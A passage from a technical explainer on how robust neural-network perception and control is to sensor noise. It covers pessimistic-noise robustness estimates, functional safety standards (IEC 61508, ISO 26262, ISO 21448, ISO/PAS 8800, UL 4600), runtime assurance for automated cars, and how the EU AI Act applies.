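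Some of the reported probabilities are so small that they have no physical meaning. In the training experiment, Webb and colleagues set the minimum at e^(−250), or about 10^(−109). A network's probability of error may well be that low under uniform noise within fixed limits, but on the road, a broken cable or an insect on the lens is far more likely than that.

### Assuming pessimistic noise

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* responds to this problem by dropping the single assumed distribution. The paper considers a whole set of distributions and takes the lowest probability that the output stays correct:

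NPPR = min P[f(x + δ) = y], over all noise distributions in the set

Strictly, this value is the infimum over the set, since the set may not contain a worst distribution. If the set includes the real noise distribution, the true robustness is at least this value.

The researchers look for the worst distribution by training a small network to produce harmful noise. The network combines several bell curves, samples a coarse pattern from them, enlarges the pattern to the size of the image, and limits how far each pixel value can change. Training adjusts the bell curves to make the classifier fail as often as possible. Because the pattern starts out coarse, neighbouring pixels tend to change together, unlike in ordinary random noise.

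The table shows the share of correct answers that a ResNet-18 classifier kept on CIFAR-10. The limit is the largest permitted change in a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the pessimistic noise column, the noise depends on both the image and its correct label.

| Limit | Uniform noise | Pessimistic noise | Attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8 levels | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
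| 16 levels | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.1% |

Pessimistic noise caused roughly 9 to 13 times as many errors as uniform noise. With Gaussian noise and a limit of 16 levels, the classifier kept 95.3% accuracy, so choosing between uniform and Gaussian noise made much less difference than searching for a harmful distribution. On the other networks and datasets too, pessimistic noise caused more errors than ordinary noise but fewer than deliberate attacks.

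The method also relies on assumptions, including which distributions to consider. An unrestricted set includes noise that always makes the most harmful change, so the result is the same as adversarial robustness. A narrower set gives a more useful answer but requires a justification for excluding the other distributions. The paper describes its distribution as learned from data, but the data are images and the classifier's responses to them, not recordings of sensor noise. The training doesn't check whether a real camera could produce the resulting patterns.

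The search may also miss the worst distribution in the set, which makes the estimate too optimistic. In theory, noise that can adapt to each image should do at least as much harm as noise that cannot. In the test with a limit of 16 levels, however, the classifier kept 84.2% of its correct answers when the noise depended on the image and only 73.3% when it did not. Noise that depended only on the correct label reduced this to 64.9%. The 76.3% in the table is not a true lower bound, because the same paper reports a more harmful distribution within the same limit. Using a different network to extract features from the images changed the estimate from 76.3% to 86.4%.

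The limit on each pixel is also a strong assumption. In the earlier dim-light example, photon noise typically changed a dark pixel by about 7 levels. With Gaussian noise of that size, about 2% of values change by more than the limit of 16 levels, so nearly every noisy image would exceed it in at least one pixel. Glare can change a pixel by more than 150 levels. The pessimistic estimate allows for bad distributions within the limit, but it does not cover changes beyond it.

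The tests also covered only failure rates of several percent or more, far above the rates of catastrophic errors. The researchers estimated these rates by plain sampling, which would not reveal a one-in-a-million error. Multilevel splitting could in principle estimate the probability of such an error under the pessimistic distribution. But the training rewards noise that makes the classifier fail often across many images, and the noise that causes a very rare catastrophe may be quite different.

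## What safety engineering standards require

Nobody can measure the rate of a very rare failure before a product goes on sale, so safety standards also regulate how engineers analyse, design and check the product. The oldest standards deal mainly with broken parts and design mistakes. They work well for a flipped bit or a failed thermometer, but they need additions to cover a neural network that misreads a foggy image while every part is working.

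### Integrity levels and failure rates

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both require engineers to list the hazards, judge how serious each one is, and assign an integrity level that determines how strict the design and testing must be.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 4 function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. One that acts only in emergencies must fail less than once in 10,000 emergencies. The SIL 3 limit for emergency functions is one failure in 1,000. The two-out-of-three vote described earlier just meets that limit, not counting failures of the valve.

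ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), A to D. Engineers rate the severity of the possible harm from 1 to 3, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur from 1 to 4, and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid it from 1 to 3. The sum of the three ratings gives the level: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Losing the brakes on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3, so it is ASIL D. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls the third rating potentially problematic for cars with nobody on board. Without a driver to step in, the natural choice is often the worst rating, which raises the level.

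For ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Suppose a processor develops a dangerous fault once in a million hours on average. If its self-checks catch 99.5% of these faults in time, the rest cause an average of 0.5 dangerous failures per 100 million hours, half the limit.

The target does not cover design mistakes, which do not occur at random. Engineers call their effects systematic failures. To prevent them, the standards require reviews, coding rules and tests that become stricter at higher levels. The flaw in the Airbus A330's filter was a design mistake.

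### When nothing has broken

In the earlier example, the network misses a pedestrian whose coat almost matches the road in fog, even though the hardware failure rate is zero. The camera measures the light correctly, the memory stores the right numbers, and the processor runs the network exactly as its developers trained it.

The obstacle detector in the earlier example raised 3.6 false alarms an hour. That is 360 million times the rate that ASIL D allows for hardware failures, but none of those false alarms would count towards the target.

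Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. One could call the missed pedestrian a systematic failure, because a better design might have prevented it. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) acknowledges this interpretation but sets out separate measures for such errors. A code review can find a programming mistake but cannot reveal that a correctly programmed network fails in fog.

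Different standards therefore cover different disturbances in a car:

| Disturbance | Main standards |
|---|---|
| Flipped bit, broken or stuck sensor | ISO 26262 |
| Photon noise, glare, fog, radar clutter | ISO 21448 |
| Electromagnetic interference | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and test standards such as ISO 11452 |
| Deliberate attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

### Low sun under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a gap in a system's specification or a limit on what its technology can do. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, written while the standard was still a draft, gives a camera blinded by direct sunlight as an example of a technological limit.

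Suppose the example car drives itself at 30 m/s towards a low sun. With assumed figures, the process runs as follows:

1. Specification (Clause 5). Engineers describe the function, the sensors and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Here, the domain includes dry roads in daylight, with no limit on how low the sun may be.
2. Hazards (Clause 6). The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian. Engineers rate the severity, exposure and controllability, and set an acceptance criterion. In this example, no single cause may lead to more than one such collision in 100 million hours.
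3. Causes (Clause 7). The camera saturates in direct sunlight, and the network has seen few images of low sun. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in front of a low sun. Suppose the sun dazzles the camera 1% of the time, a pedestrian makes hard braking necessary once in 1,000 hours, and glare hides one in five of these pedestrians for too long. The collision rate is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2, or 200 per 100 million hours, which is 200 times the limit.
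4. Changes (Clause 8). Engineers add a radar that misses one in 100 of the hidden pedestrians, which cuts the rate to 2 per 100 million hours. They also make the car slow to 20 m/s in glare. It then needs 33 m to stop, so with a pedestrian 80 m ahead it can lose 23 readings and still stop in time, compared with one reading at 30 m/s. If glare now hides only one pedestrian in 50 for too long, the rate falls to 0.2.
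5. Testing (Clauses 9 to 11). Engineers test the known danger by driving towards a dummy in low sun. They also use long drives and simulations to look for conditions that nobody listed, such as the sun's reflection on a wet road.
6. Release and operation (Clauses 12 and 13). The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then monitors cars on the road. It might find, for example, that scratches make older cameras more prone to glare.

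If the risk is too high at any stage, the engineers return to step 4. A change can also create a new hazard. For example, slowing down in glare might cause a rear-end collision, so that risk needs its own analysis. Clause 8 also lists handing control to the driver, but sun that dazzles the camera may also dazzle the driver.

Breaking the risk into parts makes testing easier. The car meets a pedestrian in glare once in 100,000 hours, so it can fail in one such encounter in 1,000 and still meet the criterion. By the rule of three, 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would demonstrate this with 95% confidence, whereas ordinary driving would take 300 million hours. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) examines how engineers can derive such test targets from an acceptance criterion. The reduction in testing depends on the two assumed frequencies and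 on how closely the staged encounters resemble real ones, and it applies only to dangers that somebody has already identified.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, criticise the standard for having no way to describe sequences of errors. A run of missed detections can cause a crash even though any one of them might be harmless alone. Their method starts from the crash, works backwards to the pattern of errors that would produce it, and limits how often that pattern may occur. For the example car at 30 m/s, with a pedestrian 80 m ahead, the dangerous pattern is two missed readings in a row. A requirement on average accuracy would not limit this pattern, because the same share of misses can be scattered or clustered.

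### Guidance on machine learning

ISO 21448 names machine learning as an area where these problems are particularly relevant, but it covers driving systems in general. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers three kinds of error in the learned parts themselves: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Examples would be, respectively, a network that misses a pedestrian in glare, one trained on images its developers mislabelled, and one with a flipped bit in a stored weight.

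The document's table of contents includes a workflow for deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The workflow includes defining the range of inputs more precisely and managing uncertainty. For instance, "detect pedestrians" could become separate requirements for different distances, light levels and amounts of glare, each with a limit on consecutive misses. The document does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so engineers still have to justify their own choice of tests and limits.

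ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety systems of all kinds, including industrial plants. It is a technical report, which offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text. The report first classifies AI by its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
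|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | Network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Belongs to a safety-related system but makes no decisions for it | Network that diagnoses a dirty lens |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | Tool that generates test cases |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Plant controller that changes how often a shutdown is needed |
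| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Isolated entertainment system |

The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification, to fill the gaps. According to the report, there are no known suitable methods for Class III at any usage level except D. It describes deep learning models as likely to fall mostly into Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be Class I.

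The learned plant controllers described earlier are at level C because they can change how often the shutdown system has to act. If such a controller is also Class III, the report offers no accepted way to show that it is safe enough.

At levels A to C, the report's example scheme allows learning only during development. A model that keeps learning in operation gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

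### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* builds part of one for a track detector and splits the goal of robustness into two claims. The first is that robustness to deliberate attacks is irrelevant in this application. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the application has to approve this claim. The second is that the detector is robust enough to conditions such as sensor noise, bad light, dust, droplets and lens defects. Each claim needs evidence, so a critic can object to a particular step rather than the whole system.

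UL 4600's central requirement for products that operate without human supervision is a safety case. According to UL, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. Koopman, a principal author of UL 4600, and Widen describe two ways in which it goes further than common practice under ISO 26262. UL 4600 counts losses such as property damage as well as injuries, and it strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. If a car has 50 hazards that each cause one crash in 100 million hours, each hazard may look acceptable on its own, but together they cause one crash every two million hours.

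The weakness of this approach is that the company writing the safety case also defines what "safe" means. A reviewer can check whether the argument supports that definition, but two companies may set very different limits and both conform to UL 4600.

Opinions also differ on whether the older standards are sufficient. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for automation at levels 3 to 5, and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a specification for automated driving. ISO 21448 includes those levels in its scope, so the disagreement is about whether its methods are adequate.

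### Current editions

Most of these documents were under revision or due for it in 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* and the consultancy Omnex (2026) give the expected dates for the third editions.

| Document | Current edition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Third edition expected in early 2027 |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Third edition planned for the second quarter of 2028 |
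| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Marked for revision in October 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | First, 2024 | ISO/IEC TS 22440 to build on it |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | No newer edition announced |

The third edition of UL 4600 added coverage of self-driving lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). According to IEC's summary of the changes, the new Part 1 of IEC 61508 will distinguish more clearly between the integrity level a function needs and the protection it has achieved against design mistakes. That distinction is important for learned models because their errors come mostly from design and training.

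### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also limit the damage a learned controller causes without proving that the controller is safe. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor checks how close the system is to a safety limit, and a backup controller takes over if the system gets too close. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly. If both work and receive accurate data, the system stays within the limit whatever the learned controller does. ASTM F3269 describes this approach for aircraft, and TR 5469 includes switching and supervision among its protective measures.

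The monitor must switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. For a car approaching another road user, a simple rule is to switch when the measured distance d satisfies

d < (v² − w²)/(2b) + v·t + kσ

Here v is the car's speed, w is the other road user's speed in the same direction, and b is the braking strength, assumed to be the same for both. The time t covers the wait for the next reading and the delay before the brakes act. The last term is a margin for noise, where σ is the typical error in the measured distance and k is the number of typical errors the margin covers.

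With a braking strength of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.3 s, a typical error of 2 m and k = 5, the example car must switch 94 m before a stationary obstacle (75 m for braking, 9 m for the delay and 10 m for error). Behind a lorry also travelling at 30 m/s, the braking term is zero and the switching distance is 19 m.

Under this rule, noise can make the monitor switch too late if the measured distance is too long, or needlessly if it is too short. The 10 m margin makes late switching very unlikely. If the learned controller follows the lorry at a steady 23 m and the errors are independent and Gaussian, 2.3% of readings fall below 19 m. At ten readings a second, the monitor would then intervene needlessly about every four seconds. At a following distance of 29 m, it would do so about once every 97 hours. With a perfect sensor, the car could follow at just over 9 m, so noise adds 10 m to guard against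 late switching and another 10 m to guard against needless switching.

If the radar overestimates the lorry's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated switching distance is about 5 m too short. This constant error uses up half of a margin that was meant only for random noise.

Switching back to the learned controller requires a separate rule. If control returned as soon as the distance exceeded 19 m, noise could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. Engineers can require a larger distance before switching back, like the deadband on a plant alarm. They also have to test the transition itself, where the Airbus filter failed.

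A more serious problem arises if the monitor uses the same list of objects as the learned controller. When glare removes the pedestrian from that list, the monitor has no distance to check. The mathematical proof is still correct, but it assumes the monitor's data are accurate. The monitor therefore needs an independent sensor, or it must limit the car's speed according to how far ahead the view is confirmed clear. By the same rule, a clear view of 80 m allows about 98 km/h, and one of 40 m in fog allows about 62 km/h.

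### No instant safe state

In a plant, the backup may only need to close a valve. The example car needs 75 m to stop even with hard braking. Braking gently at 2 m/s² gives the traffic behind more time to react, but the car then has to steer safely for 15 seconds over 225 m, perhaps with the damaged sensors that caused the switch to the backup. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to keep it flying until it lands.

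Stopping or pulling over can also do harm. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, some because the cars had stopped in the way. In another case, an overloaded mobile network stranded many robotaxis at once. A noisy monitor that triggers needless stops would create the same dangers more often, although these cases did not involve sensor noise.

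Koopman and Widen also argue that an automated car must enforce the limits of its operational design domain. A company can forbid driving in thick fog, but a car may still enter a fog bank at full speed. The backup must handle the first seconds in the fog, even though the main system was not designed for those conditions.

### The EU AI Act and vehicles

The EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be robust. Under *Article 15*, available online from the European Commission, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. They may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, which could include runtime assurance. The requirement plausibly covers glare and sensor noise.

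Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate and does not list the disturbances a system must withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* connects Article 15 to Article 9, which requires the provider to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. For a camera system, those risks presumably include low sun.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

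Article 15 largely does not apply directly to cars, which belong to Section B of Annex I, the list of products with their own approval rules. Only a few other articles of the Act apply to them. Under those articles, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 to make its perception network robust to noise, but future approval rules may contain a similar one. Aircraft are in a comparable position.

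The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to Section B. For machinery, however, the Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect the Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Industrial controllers may be harder to classify. A system fulfils a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the regulation excludes systems meant only to improve performance. A learned controller that saves steam would seem to be excluded, but the definition of a safety component also covers parts whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people. The classification may therefore depend on whether a computer that works correctly but misreads a noisy sensor has malfunctioned, which is the same question that led to ISO 21448.

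### Can a learned component earn a high integrity level?

Engineers disagree on whether a learned component can achieve a high integrity level by itself or must always have a conventional backup. Existing standards tend to be cautious. TR 5469 notes that some of them explicitly forbid AI, and the current edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

The argument for requiring a backup is that the usual evidence of safety does not work for a large neural network. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement and check that tests have run every line of code. But a network's behaviour comes from its training data, and there is no complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. A single image may run almost every line of the network's code, so running every line does not show that the network works in fog. Testing alone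 also cannot practically demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in 100 million hours.

Supporters of learned components can point out that a network small enough for formal verification, such as the collision predictor that Webb and colleagues tested, might meet demands that a camera network with millions of inputs cannot. Conventional software has flaws too, as the Airbus case shows. No conventional program recognises pedestrians nearly as well as a good network, so requiring an equally capable conventional backup would in practice ban automated pedestrian recognition.

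ISO 26262 offers a possible compromise called decomposition, in which independent parts share a safety requirement. One option, also used in runtime assurance, assigns all of ASIL D to a conventional monitor and leaves the learned controller with only ordinary quality requirements. Another assigns ASIL B to each of two channels. Two learned channels could in theory meet ASIL D this way if each reached ASIL B and they were sufficiently independent. A camera network and a radar network would be more likely to meet the independence requirement than two camera networks trained on the same images, which would probably fail it.

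The argument for a conventional backup is strongest where the danger can be measured directly, such as a tank's temperature or the distance to a lorry, and weaker where safety depends on recognising a hazard. A simple radar check may detect a solid object in the lane, but it cannot predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

Relying on the simple check alone would mean driving slowly near people. From 30 km/h, the example car can stop in 8.3 m, including the 0.3 s delay, so it can avoid the child who steps out 10 m ahead if the sensor measures the distance accurately. From 50 km/h it needs about 20 m, so it would have to recognise the danger before the child enters the road.
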